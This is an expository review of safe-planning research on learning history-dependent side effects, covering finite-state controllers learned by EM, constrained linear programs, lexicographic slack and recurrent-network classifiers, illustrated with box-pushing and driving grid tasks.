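Suppose a controller has two nodes, A and B, between the start and the terminal node. The first observation, "splash" or "dry", moves it to A or B, and the second, "arrived", always moves it to the terminal node. Of the two training trips, one has a splash and a severe side effect, and the other is dry and has no side effect.

Suppose we start by guessing that "splash" leads to B, "dry" leads to A, a trip that ends from B has a severe side effect, and a trip that ends from A has none, each with probability 0.6. Each product in the table is a forward probability times a backward one.

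| Trip | Product for A | Product for B | Probability that the trip visited B |
|---|---|---|---|
| splash, severe | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69 |
| dry, no side effect | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31 |

There is only one splash trip, so the new probability that "splash" leads to B is 0.69. The expected number of trips that are at B when they end is 0.69 + 0.31 = 1, of which 0.69 are severe, so the new probability of "severe" from B is also 0.69. By symmetry, the other two guesses also rise to 0.69. The controller now gives each trip's correct category a probability of 0.57, up from 0.52. Three more updates raise the guesses to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998, and B becomes the node for "somebody splashed".

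EM's result depends on the starting guesses. If they were all 0.5, no update would change them. If A and B swapped starting values, A would become the splash node. In larger controllers, EM can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (2023), a master's thesis on the same method, Srivastava therefore ran EM from ten random starting points and kept the controller that was most accurate on the test trips.

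### How accurate the controllers were

The two tasks were again pushing a box and driving on 15-by-15 grids. For the box, the side effect was now mild if up to 25% of the rug was dirty at the end and severe if more was. The trips came from an agent that mostly followed its fastest policy but sometimes took a random action. Fixed rules assigned the labels, so they had none of the mistakes or disagreements that real passengers would introduce. Srivastava and colleagues trained the box controllers on 75 trips and tested them on 305. For driving, which had longer trips and a more complex rule, they trained on 300 and tested on 1,155.

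The F-1 score for a category combines the share of predictions of that category that were right with the share of trips in that category that the controller found. A perfect score is 1.

| Nodes | Box: F-1 for none / mild / severe | Box: accuracy | Driving: F-1 for none / mild / severe | Driving: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 / 0.48 / 0.45 | 67.0% | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.67 | 67.0% |
| 5 | 0.67 / 0.49 / 0.52 | 68.0% | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.65 | 66.7% |
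| 6 | 0.68 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 69.0% | 0.52 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 74.3% |
| 7 | 0.80 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 86.0% | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.87 | 89.3% |
| 8 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 91.4% | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 92.8% |
| 9 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 91.3% | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.88 | 91.7% |

Larger controllers take longer to train, so for each task Srivastava and colleagues chose the smallest controller that had about 90% accuracy and did similarly well on all three categories. The box controller had eight nodes (91.4%) and the driving controller had seven (89.3%). Performance on the driving task got worse with nine nodes, which they attribute to overfitting, meaning the controller had learned quirks of the training trips.

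The reported accuracy is higher than all three F-1 scores in nearly every row. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of those scores, so it can't exceed all of them. The accuracy column must therefore measure something else, or the two sets of figures come from different runs. The F-1 scores are a safer guide, at 0.83 to 0.86 for the chosen box controller and 0.85 to 0.87 for the driving one. These are probably still a little high, because the test trips were also used to select the best of the ten runs.

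Still, 75 labelled trips were enough to learn most of a rule that no penalty on single actions could express. But the scores apply to trips like those in the test set, and a planner that tries to avoid side effects may choose very different routes.

### The labelling function already contains part of the answer

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the labelling function comes with the problem. For driving, it distinguishes puddles with pedestrians nearby from puddles without them. A designer who wrote those labels already suspected that speed, puddles and pedestrians mattered. The learned controller captures how these facts combine over a trip, such as whether one fast crossing is too many or the limit is a quarter of the route. Learning it closes only part of the specification gap, because more examples can't supply facts that the labelling function leaves out.

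Each proposition a designer adds to cover a fact that might matter doubles the number of possible observations. Four propositions allow 16 observations and twelve allow 4,096, and every node needs separate transition probabilities for each observation. Srivastava and colleagues point out that many combinations never occur in practice. But if a combination that can occur is missing from the training trips, EM has no data for estimating the controller's response to it, so that response is arbitrary.

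The labelling function can also make mistakes, for example if a camera misses a puddle. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of perfect labels a key limitation of most methods for learning reward machines, since errors in detecting events lead to incorrect machines. Their method works with probabilities. In one example, a robot that is about 65% sure it has reached the coffee machine puts a probability of about 65% on the "has coffee" node and 35% on the previous one.

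Parac and colleagues learn the machine with a program that looks for a short set of rules and adds a penalty for each example the rules fail to explain. The program can therefore ignore a doubtful example instead of adding a rule to fit it. They tested the method on a grid of offices and in a continuous space with moving balls. It did about as well as hand-written machines and better than a recurrent neural network given the same noisy labels.

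Other researchers have tried to learn without being given a labelling function. Hyde and Santos (2024) learn the hidden triggers of a reward directly from data. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns the labelling function and the machine together from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes in the machine. A program then searches for a labelling function and a machine that satisfy every such condition.

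In one test, a warehouse robot on a 4-by-4 grid travelled between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous squares. Without anyone naming the important places, the method learned to give the pick-up point, the drop-off point and the dangerous squares their own labels and to group all the other squares together.

However, even small grids required a lot of data. A second test, also on 16 squares, involved 414 million pairs of histories to tell apart, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduced this to 292,000 pairs by choosing the most informative ones. The method also requires the expert's policy, so it could learn about a side effect only from an expert who already avoids it. Because the method labels individual squares, the labels would not carry over to a new map, whereas a proposition such as "puddle without pedestrians" applies to any map.

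### Why no finite controller can track a proportion

Even with perfect labels, a controller with a fixed number of nodes can't apply the 25% rule exactly to trips of every length. This follows from a counting argument that is not from Srivastava and colleagues.

Suppose a controller has M nodes and deterministic transitions. Imagine M + 1 cars, each with its own copy of the controller. The first car begins its trip with one fast crossing, the second with two in a row, and so on. After these crossings, at least two copies must be at the same node, because there are more cars than nodes. Let k and l be the numbers of fast crossings for two such cars, with k < l.

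Both cars now drive another 3k steps without a fast crossing, and arrive. The first has made fast crossings on k of its 4k steps, which is exactly 25%, so its trip is acceptable. The second has made them on l of its l + 3k steps, which is more than 25%, so its trip is mild. With k = 3 and l = 5, for example, the shares are 3 out of 12 (25%) and 5 out of 14 (36%). But both copies of the controller were at the same node and then received the same observations, so they output the same label, which is wrong for one of the trips.

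Letting the controller move between nodes at random doesn't solve the problem. After k fast crossings, it has some probability of being at each node. Among enough values of k, two must give almost the same probabilities, and identical observations afterwards can't increase the difference. The controller therefore can't be right at least 60% of the time on both trips.

If trips have a maximum length, a finite controller can apply the rule exactly, but the number of nodes it needs grows with that length. The shortest route between opposite corners of the driving grid takes 28 steps. For trips up to that length, with puddles anywhere on the route, the same argument shows that an exact controller needs at least eight nodes to distinguish cars that begin with 0, 1, ..., 7 fast crossings. The seven-node driving controller can therefore only approximate the rule. The approximation loses little accuracy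 if most trips are well above or below 25%.

A designer who knew the rule could use a single running score, adding 3 for each fast crossing and subtracting 1 for any other step. The trip is mild if the final score is above zero. The score can grow without limit, so no fixed set of nodes can replace it.

The rule for the rug is easier because a rug has a fixed number of squares. If it has 20, the controller only has to count to six. But pushing the box over the same square twice dirties it only once, so the labelling function would have to mark newly dirtied squares. If it marked only that the box was on the rug, the controller would count some squares twice.

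### Controllers that choose actions

Researchers originally used finite-state controllers to choose actions when an agent can't observe the state directly, and Ahmadi and colleagues use them the same way. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites work on such controllers from as early as 1980.

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 1998), each node of the controller specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node. This makes a policy easy to evaluate, because its value is the solution to a set of linear equations, one for each node-state pair. The algorithm then improves the controller by changing, adding or removing nodes. On nine small test problems, it was consistently faster than the standard method, and in one case it took 3 seconds instead of 171.

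Hansen also notes that some problems have no optimal finite controller. The algorithm may then keep improving the controller without ever reaching an optimal one. On several test problems, it built controllers with hundreds of nodes and still had not converged. The 25% rule has the same difficulty, since each extra node improves the controller but no finite number of nodes is enough.

Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, instead fixed the number of nodes in advance and looked for the best controller of that size. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their algorithms work on the product MDP, which Srivastava and colleagues also use for planning. In a companion paper, *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 1999),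 an agent learns a controller by trial and error without a model of its environment, though it may find only a locally optimal one.

Both papers observe that a finite controller can store only a limited number of events but can keep them indefinitely. For example, the "somebody splashed" node still records a splash from the first minute of an hour-long trip, which a memory of the last ten steps would have lost.

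### Other ways to learn the machine

Some methods learn a machine without anyone judging the trajectories. In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues look for the reward machine that best predicts which observations can come next. Their search changes one transition at a time and keeps a list of recent machines to avoid revisiting them. On three grid tasks, most of the machines it found within 100 steps predicted at least as well as hand-written ones.

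A past splash is relevant because it affects how people judge the whole trip. It usually has no effect on what the car observes next, so a machine could predict observations perfectly without recording the splash. Predicting observations would therefore be a poor way to learn about splashing.

The method most similar to Srivastava and colleagues' is probably the one in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022). It also uses a form of EM, but its hidden states are pairs of an environment state and a node, so it has to learn how the environment behaves as well as what the task is.

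These methods differ in whether the learner can ask questions. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the term "passive learning" for methods that, like Srivastava and colleagues', must learn from a fixed set of trips. An active learner could instead ask the passenger about the trip that would best separate the remaining candidate controllers. If one candidate allowed two fast crossings and another allowed only one, asking about a trip with two would rule one of them out. Shehab and colleagues similarly look for pairs of histories on which half of the candidate machines disagree with the other half.

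### Can people read the nodes?

Srivastava and colleagues describe controllers as more explainable than black-box models. This is clearly true of a hand-drawn counter with nodes named "none", "one" and "two or more". But the nodes of a learned controller have no names, and the random starting guesses can decide which node stands for a splash, as the two-node example showed. Somebody therefore has to work out what each node means from its probabilities.

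That takes some effort even for a small controller. There are six possible observations while the car is on its way, because each of three puddle situations can occur at two speeds. If the seven nodes of the driving controller include the start and terminal nodes, the other five have 30 sets of transition probabilities in total. The nodes are also hard to name if the transitions between them are uncertain. If two splashes lead to a node only 70% of the time, "two splashes" is not an accurate name for it.

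The published experiments measured how well the controllers predicted side effects and helped a planner avoid them, but not whether people could understand the controllers. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) addresses readability more directly by converting an existing strategy into a concise controller. A designer might similarly simplify a learned controller by replacing each probabilistic transition with the most likely one and merging nodes that behave alike, then test the result on labelled trajectories.

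Even if the nodes have no names, a designer who disagrees with a "severe" label can run the trip through the controller one step at a time, as in the four-step example, and find the observation that moved the controller to a different node.

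## Planning with the learned controller

The controller only classifies finished trips, so the car still needs a policy for driving. In the second half of their method, Srivastava and colleagues combine the controller with the car's navigation model and search for a policy that does well on the task and rarely produces trips the controller would classify as harmful.

The user sets two kinds of limit: the slack, here written ζ, and a tolerance threshold α<sub>c</sub> for each category c. The threshold is the highest expected frequency that the user accepts, and it can differ between mild and severe side effects. If V* is the best possible expected task value and V<sup>π</sup> is the value of policy π, the planner has to maximise V<sup>π</sup> subject to

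V* − V<sup>π</sup> ≤ ζ

Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> Pr(E<sub>t</sub> = c; π) ≤ α<sub>c</sub> for every category c

where E<sub>t</sub> is the category that the controller outputs at step t. It outputs a category only once per trip, so without the discount factor γ the sum would be the probability that a trip ends in category c.

### Counting visits instead of choosing probabilities

This problem is hard to solve in its original form. For example, the probability that the car goes fast at two puddles in a row is the product of its probabilities of going fast at each one. Products like this make the constraints non-linear and non-convex in the policy's probabilities, so a solver can return a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

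The solver can avoid this difficulty by using occupancy measures as its unknowns. The occupancy measure y(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run, with a visit t steps into the run weighted by γ<sup>t</sup>. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the expected total reward is then the sum of the occupancies weighted by the rewards r(s, a). This turns a constrained MDP into a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can find the best solution.

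Applying the thresholds requires indexing the occupancies by the controller's node as well. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use y(u, s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a when the controller is at node u and the environment is in state s. The pairs (u, s) are the states of the product MDP.

### The linear program, line by line

The program maximises the task reward:

Σ<sub>u,s,a</sub> r(s, a) · y(u, s, a)

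The reward does not depend on the node, so adding the controller leaves the original task unchanged.

The flow constraints ensure that some policy could actually produce the occupancies. For every pair (u′, s′),

Σ<sub>a</sub> y(u′, s′, a) = b<sub>0</sub>(u′, s′) + γ Σ<sub>u,s,a</sub> P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) · y(u, s, a).

The left side is how often the agent acts at this pair, and the right side is how often it gets there, by starting there with probability b<sub>0</sub> or by arriving from another pair. P is the probability of the next state times the learned probability of the next node. Without these constraints, the solver could give a rewarding state any number of visits. Every occupancy must also be nonnegative.

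The next line calculates how often each category occurs:

y(c) = Σ<sub>u,s,a</sub> y(u, s, a) Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(u<sub>⊥</sub>, s′ | u, s, a) · ω(c | u, σ)

For every action that might end a trip, this multiplies the number of times the agent takes it by the probability that the controller moves to its terminal node u<sub>⊥</sub> and outputs category c. Srivastava proves that the result equals the discounted frequency in the original constraint, with the controller's predictions in place of the real categories.

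The last two lines apply the user's limits:

y(c) ≤ α<sub>c</sub> for every category c

V* − Σ<sub>u,s,a</sub> r(s, a) · y(u, s, a) ≤ ζ

The planner finds V* beforehand by solving the original task without regard to side effects. Once the solver has the best occupancies, the probability of each action is its share of the visits to that pair:

π(a | u, s) = y(u, s, a) / Σ<sub>a′</sub> y(u, s, a′)

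### Reading off a policy

Take the earlier road where the car meets puddle A on half of its trips and puddle B on every trip, with the same costs (1 for going fast, and 4 at A or 2 at B for going slowly). The user accepts two fast crossings on 10% of trips. Ignoring discounting, the best occupancies are:

| Puddle | Node | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no fast crossing yet | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | no fast crossing yet | 0.5 | 0 |
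| B | one fast crossing | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the car reaches B after one fast crossing, it therefore goes fast with probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%. The average cost is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.9. A car that ignores the rule has an average cost of 1.5, so this plan needs a slack of at least 0.4.

The solution makes the car choose at random, which is normal for constrained problems. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, point out that random choices let a planner use all of an allowance, whereas a policy with one fixed action per state may have to leave part of it unused. Here a fixed policy would break the rule on half of the trips or none, so the car would always have to obey it, at a cost of 2.0. A designer may still prefer a fixed policy because it is easier to understand, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

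The formula for π is undefined for a pair that the plan never visits, because it divides zero by zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the policy can be arbitrary there, since the agent never reaches such a pair. That is true only if the model is right. A real car might skid into a street that is unreachable in the model, so the designer should specify a cautious default for such pairs.

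### The slack only accepts or rejects a plan

Because the program already maximises task value, the slack constraint never changes which policy it selects. The constraint can only rule that policy out for losing too much task value. On the two-puddle road with a threshold of 10%, slacks of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same policy, while with a slack of 0.3 there is no solution. A user who wants fewer side effects has to lower the threshold, since more slack makes no difference once a solution exists.

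The lexicographic method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which learns a penalty for each action, does the reverse by minimising harm within the slack, so it can always fall back on the original policy. Miura and colleagues regard this as an advantage of lexicographic problems, because a limit that is too tight can make a constrained problem impossible to solve. On the two-puddle road, minimising harm with a slack of 0.3 would give a car that breaks the rule on 20% of trips. That exceeds the user's threshold but is much lower than the 50% for the car that ignores the rule.

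A designer could get the same information by solving Srivastava and colleagues' program without the slack constraint. The solution's loss of task value is the least slack that the chosen thresholds require.

### Wrapping the box

Srivastava and colleagues compared the two ways of using slack on two box-pushing maps, one 4 by 1 squares and the other 4 by 2, each with a rug. Moving one square costs 1, picking up the box costs 2, and wrapping it in a protective sheet costs 5. A wrapped box does not dirty the rug. The user allows a total slack of 5 and no side effects.

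With a discount factor of 0.99, the lexicographic method's allowance for each state is

η = (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05.

Wrapping the box loses about 5 in a single step, a hundred times the per-step allowance, so the method rules it out. The robot therefore dirtied the rug even when it had an exact model of the side effects. Under this formula, the robot could wrap the box only if the total slack were about 500. The linear program limits only the total loss, so it can use all the slack on one action. With the linear program, the robot wrapped the box and caused no side effects.

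The formula for the allowance comes from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015). Wray and colleagues designed it for the worst case and add that a designer can relax it in practice. Without some relaxation, the method is badly suited to harms that could be prevented by a single precaution that greatly sets back the main task. Miura and colleagues note that restricting actions state by state can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

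### Results on the larger maps

The main experiments used 15-by-15 grids, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of zero for every kind of side effect. Srivastava and colleagues tested slacks of 15%, 20% and 25% of the original task value and simulated each policy 10,000 times. In the "single action" tests, the controllers had four nodes, and any push over the rug or fast crossing of a puddle counted as a side effect. The "whole trip" tests used the mild and severe categories and the larger controllers described earlier. The table shows the share of runs with a side effect.

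| Task and rule | Original policy | Lexicographic method, learned penalties | Lexicographic method, exact penalties | Linear program with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, single action | 97% | 97% | 97% | no solution at 15% slack, 0% at 20% and 25% |
| Driving, single action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box, whole trip | 2% mild, 95% severe | 2–3% mild, 94–95% severe | 3% mild, 95% severe at 20% and 25% slack | no solution at 15% slack, 0% at 20% and 25% |
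| Driving, whole trip | 100% severe | 94–99% severe | 99% severe | 0% |

For the box under the whole-trip rule, the published figures for the lexicographic method with exact penalties at 15% slack are 95% mild and 2% severe. The pattern is reversed at the other two slacks, so these two numbers are probably swapped.

Zero in 10,000 runs is strong evidence that the true rate in the simulator is below about 0.03%. The 0.05% for driving is five runs in 10,000, which is small but above the program's threshold of zero.

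In further tests with a slack of 15%, Srivastava raised the thresholds to allow 10% severe and 10% mild side effects in one setting, 10% severe and 20% mild in another, and more in a third. The eight-node box controller and the seven-node driving controller avoided all side effects in every setting. Smaller controllers were less reliable. With five nodes, the driving program found no solution for the two tighter settings, so Srivastava reported the original policy's results instead. A deployed system would need a better fallback, because the original policy splashed pedestrians on every trip.

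These tests also suggest why the box program had no solution at 15% slack with a threshold of zero. If both sets of tests used the same maps, a plan with no real side effects existed within that slack, since the program found one when the thresholds were higher. But the controller may have assigned that plan a small probability of harm, which is enough to violate a threshold of zero. Any plan to which it assigned no probability of harm would then have needed more than 15% slack.

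### How much of this depends on memory

The whole-trip results are weaker evidence than they seem that the planner handled history-dependent side effects, because a threshold of zero removes most of that dependence. For the box, the mild category begins at 1% of the rug, so on a rug of up to 100 squares, dirtying even one square is a side effect. If the user accepts neither category, the planner only has to avoid pushing an unwrapped box over the rug, which it can do by banning one kind of action.

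In the driving test, the original policy caused only severe side effects, which are Markovian. A planner that banned driving fast through any puddle would avoid both categories of side effect without memory. The controller could still help by letting the car drive fast through some empty puddles, up to a quarter of its route, and so arrive sooner. The results tables show only side effects, so we can't tell from them whether the car saved any time this way.

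A more informative test would compare the program's task cost with that of a planner that has the same total slack but no controller. On the two-puddle road, the two costs are 2.0 and 2.5.

Memory might have mattered for a different reason in the box test. The published description of the robot's state includes the positions of the robot and the box, whether the robot is pushing, and the type of floor, but not whether the box is wrapped. If the planner's state also lacked this fact, a penalty on single actions would be the same for wrapped and unwrapped boxes. Wrapping the box would then not have reduced the penalty under the lexicographic method, however much slack it was given.

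### Why the older method did well in its own tests

The lexicographic method greatly reduced side effects in the experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, but it did little better than the original policy in those by Srivastava and colleagues. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 cut the allowance for each state from 5% of the slack to 1%. Suppose a driving route takes 28 fast moves, for a cost of 28. A slack of 25% is then 7, and the allowance for each state is 0.07. Slowing down for one puddle adds 1 to the cost, so the car can never slow down under the formula, and we would expect side effects on nearly every run. With a discount factor of 0.95, the allowance would be 0.35, which is still too small, so looser use of the formula in the original experiments probably explains part of the difference.

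The available actions also changed. In the original box task, every action cost 1 and the robot could not wrap the box, so it avoided harm by taking another route. Saisubramanian and colleagues averaged the total penalty, whereas Srivastava and colleagues measured the share of runs with any side effect. Crossing two squares of rug instead of six lowers the average penalty but not the share of runs with a side effect.

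The comparison therefore shows that the strict allowance works very badly, but it doesn't show that putting the task first works badly. Miura and colleagues solve lexicographic problems as a series of constrained problems with a limit on the total loss. This method would have allowed the robot to wrap the box. They also tested the state-by-state method on simulated racetracks, using allowances they set directly instead of deriving them from the discount factor. On two of the three tracks, its results were similar to the best possible, though they fluctuated more as the allowance changed.

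### Guarantees about predictions

Srivastava and colleagues claim bounded performance on both the task and the side effects, but the bound on side effects is less well supported. It applies to the categories that the controller predicts, while the bound on task value depends only on the navigation model, which the designer has already tested. They say that the program solves the original problem only up to the controller's accuracy, which is why they checked its policies in simulation.

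More than 10% of the planner's trips can go wrong even if the controller is about 90% accurate on test trips, because the planner does not pick trips at random. Suppose the 20 fastest routes all cause harm, and the controller wrongly approves each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If it does, the planner will take a harmful route, because it picks the fastest approved one. The car then causes harm on every trip, although the predicted frequency of harm is zero.

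The training data make such errors more likely, because trips that mostly follow the original policy contain few long detours or carefully timed changes of speed.

The controller's random transitions create another loophole. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the agent observes the current node, but the node exists only in the agent's software, so the agent presumably has to draw it at random using the learned probabilities. Suppose that after a fast crossing the two-puddle controller moves to "one fast crossing" 90% of the time and stays at "no fast crossing yet" 10% of the time. It recognises 90% of trips with two fast crossings when used as a classifier, but it does worse as a memory for planning. The best plan is to go fast at A and then go fast at B only if the node is still "no fast crossing yet". The predicted frequency of violations is zero, because the car makes a second fast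 crossing only when the controller has failed to record the first, but in reality 5% of all trips break the rule. Replacing each random transition with the most likely one would prevent this, though it might also make the controller less accurate elsewhere.

None of this did much damage in the published tests, where simulations using the true rules found almost no side effects. Outside a simulator, a designer usually doesn't have those rules, so people would have to label trips from the new policy. The designer could then add the labeled trips to the training data and plan again.

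### Discounting loosens the thresholds

The threshold applies to a discounted frequency, so a side effect counts for less the later the controller reports it. Because the controller reports the category at the end of the trip, harm on a long trip counts for less than the same harm on a short one. The figures below follow from Srivastava and colleagues' formula, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.05, but are not from their paper.

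| Steps in each run | Weight of one harmful run | Share of runs that may be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.76 | 6.6% |
| 60 | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 13.5% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.0495 | 100% |

A user who enters 0.05, expecting at most one bad trip in twenty, could therefore get almost twice as many on 60-step trips. On 300-step trips, the threshold no longer restricts anything. An agent can also meet the threshold by making harmful trips longer, as far as the slack allows. The slack has a similar problem, because wrapping the box at step 60 counts as a loss of about 2.8 instead of 5.

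Discounting affects the tests with higher thresholds but not the main results. Those used a threshold of zero, and any positive probability of harm stays positive after discounting.

If every trip has about the same length, the designer can correct for this by lowering the threshold. For trips of 60 steps, a threshold of 0.028 would give a true limit of about 5%. A better solution is to leave out the discount, so that each harmful run counts as exactly one, whatever its length. Miura and colleagues do this for tasks that end at a goal, provided that any policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite task cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) does it for runs with a fixed number of steps. It turns a safety limit on the whole trajectory into a constrained MDP by adding a memory variable to the state, and applies the constraint once, at the end.

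### The size of the program

The linear program has one unknown for every combination of node, state and action. The driving maps have 450 states, each a combination of place and speed. With seven nodes and eight possible moves (four directions at two speeds), the program has 25,200 unknowns, which is small for a modern solver. The box task is larger because its state includes the positions of both the robot and the box. There are 225 × 225 pairs of positions, and the state also records whether the robot is pushing. With eight nodes and six actions, the program could have about 4.9 million unknowns, though many of those combinations are impossible because the box moves only with the robot. Srivastava and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with 80 gigabytes of memory.

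Random transitions between the learned controller's nodes make planning take more computation. Each outcome of an action may lead to any of several nodes, instead of just one as with a hand-written counter, so each flow constraint has more terms.

Miura and colleagues took between 6 and 15 minutes to solve the full linear programs for a racetrack with about 75,000 states and three objectives. Adding a seven-node controller would raise the number of states to more than half a million. In their search-and-rescue task, which has about 89 million states, the full programs solved none of the 30 test problems within the limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory.

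Their alternative, heuristic search, begins at the starting state and adds only states that the current best plan would reach. It solved between 21 and 28 of the 30 rescue problems, depending on the settings, after generating a few thousand states on average. On the 75,000-state racetrack, it took less than a minute. It helped much less on a track where most of the states could not be ruled out, even with a good plan. Since a product MDP is an ordinary MDP, the same search should work with a controller.

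The evidence for the whole method still comes from two tasks on small grids, where the planner knew the exact probability of every movement and fixed rules supplied the labels. The method also requires discrete states that the agent can observe. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) extended the idea to continuous environments by replacing the controller with a different kind of learned model.

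## Recurrent networks in place of controllers

A planner that uses a finite-state controller needs a labelling function and a list of states. A robot that can stand anywhere in a room has no such list, and its designer may not know which facts the labelling function should report. Low and colleagues keep the labelled trajectories but train a recurrent neural network to classify them. The network processes raw states and actions instead of high-level facts, and at each step it updates a set of numbers that summarises the trajectory so far. These numbers replace the controller's node.

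After the last step, the network outputs Ĉ<sub>i</sub>(τ), the probability that trajectory τ belongs to category i. The agent then maximises its expected reward subject to

E[Ĉ<sub>i</sub>(τ)] ≤ d<sub>i</sub> for every harmful category i

where d<sub>i</sub> is the user's tolerance threshold. Harm carries no discount here, so a threshold of 0.05 means 5% of trajectories, however long they are.

### Raising the penalty until the agent meets the limit

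The policy is also a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ, so a linear program can't find the best one. Low and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ<sub>i</sub> for each limit, which acts as a penalty weight that changes during training. With J<sub>R</sub>(θ) for the expected reward, the combined objective is

L(λ, θ) = J<sub>R</sub>(θ) − Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> (E[Ĉ<sub>i</sub>(τ)] − d<sub>i</sub>).

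Training adjusts θ to raise L and each λ<sub>i</sub> to lower it, so λ<sub>i</sub> grows while harm is above the limit and shrinks while harm is below it, but never below zero. In one of their tests, λ starts at 1 and has a learning rate of 0.003. If every trajectory causes harm and the limit is 5%, a plain gradient step adds 0.003 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.00285 to λ, which reaches about 3.9 after 1,000 steps.

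The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty weight λ, but λ may not settle. On the two-puddle road, a car that remembers its first fast crossing always makes a second if λ is below 1 and never does if λ is above 1. To break the rule on exactly 10% of trips, it has to choose at random while λ stays at 1. In practice, λ can keep moving above and below 1, and the car then switches between the two behaviours.

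### Why blaming every action overcorrects

To reduce harm, the agent needs to know how a small change in θ would change the expected value of Ĉ<sub>i</sub>. The simplest estimate treats the classifier as a black box:

∇<sub>θ</sub> E[Ĉ<sub>i</sub>(τ)] = E[(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>(τ) − d<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)]

The sum gives every action in the trajectory the same weight. Suppose a car makes 60 moves, two of which are fast puddle crossings, and the classifier assigns the trip a probability of harm near 1. The update makes all 60 moves less likely, including the 58 that did no harm. Those 58 moves also occur on good trips, so the mistakes average out, but only over a very large number of trips. With a small batch, the estimate is noisy, and the classifier's errors add to the noise.

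The alternative uses the fact that the classifier is a smooth function of the trajectory. Low and colleagues write each new state as

s<sub>t+1</sub> = μ(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) + σ(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) · ξ<sub>t+1</sub>

where μ is the expected next state, σ is the size of the random variation and ξ is a random number that doesn't depend on the policy. They treat the agent's random choice of action in the same way. Once the random numbers are fixed, θ determines the whole trajectory, and the chain rule gives the effect of each action on the classifier's output. In the example, a slightly lower speed at the second puddle would greatly reduce the predicted harm, while a different speed on a dry street would hardly affect it. The update therefore changes the speed at the puddle and leaves the dry street alone. An early turn that took the car towards the puddle also gets some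 of the blame, because the model connects that turn to the later states.

This method requires a differentiable model of the environment. It also works poorly where the classifier is almost certain, because small changes to the trajectory then barely affect the output. An agent on a thoroughly harmful route would get no indication of how to improve. To prevent this, Low and colleagues train the classifier with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and makes it less certain. They also start λ above zero so that the policy doesn't settle on a harmful route early in training.

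### Results on grids, in navigation and in a server room

The main grid tests used the box-pushing and driving tasks of Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which a single action determines the side effect. The classifier therefore took one state and action at a time as input, and was trained on about 1,700 examples for box-pushing and 3,500 for driving. The penalties for mild and severe side effects were the same as before.

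| Method | Box: reward | Box: penalty | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic method with learned penalties | −30.4 | 0.8 | −26.6 | 8.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier, classifier as a black box | −28.3 | 59.0 | −28.1 | 5.1 |
| Lagrange multiplier, gradients through the classifier | −26.8 | 0.3 | −25.8 | 3.0 |

The penalty of 59.0 shows how badly the black-box estimate can do. The robot causes harm only while it is pushing the box, but the black-box method also discourages the robot's earlier actions. The other differences are less certain. In the driving task, for example, the penalties had standard deviations between 6.6 and 8.8, which are larger than the gaps between the methods.

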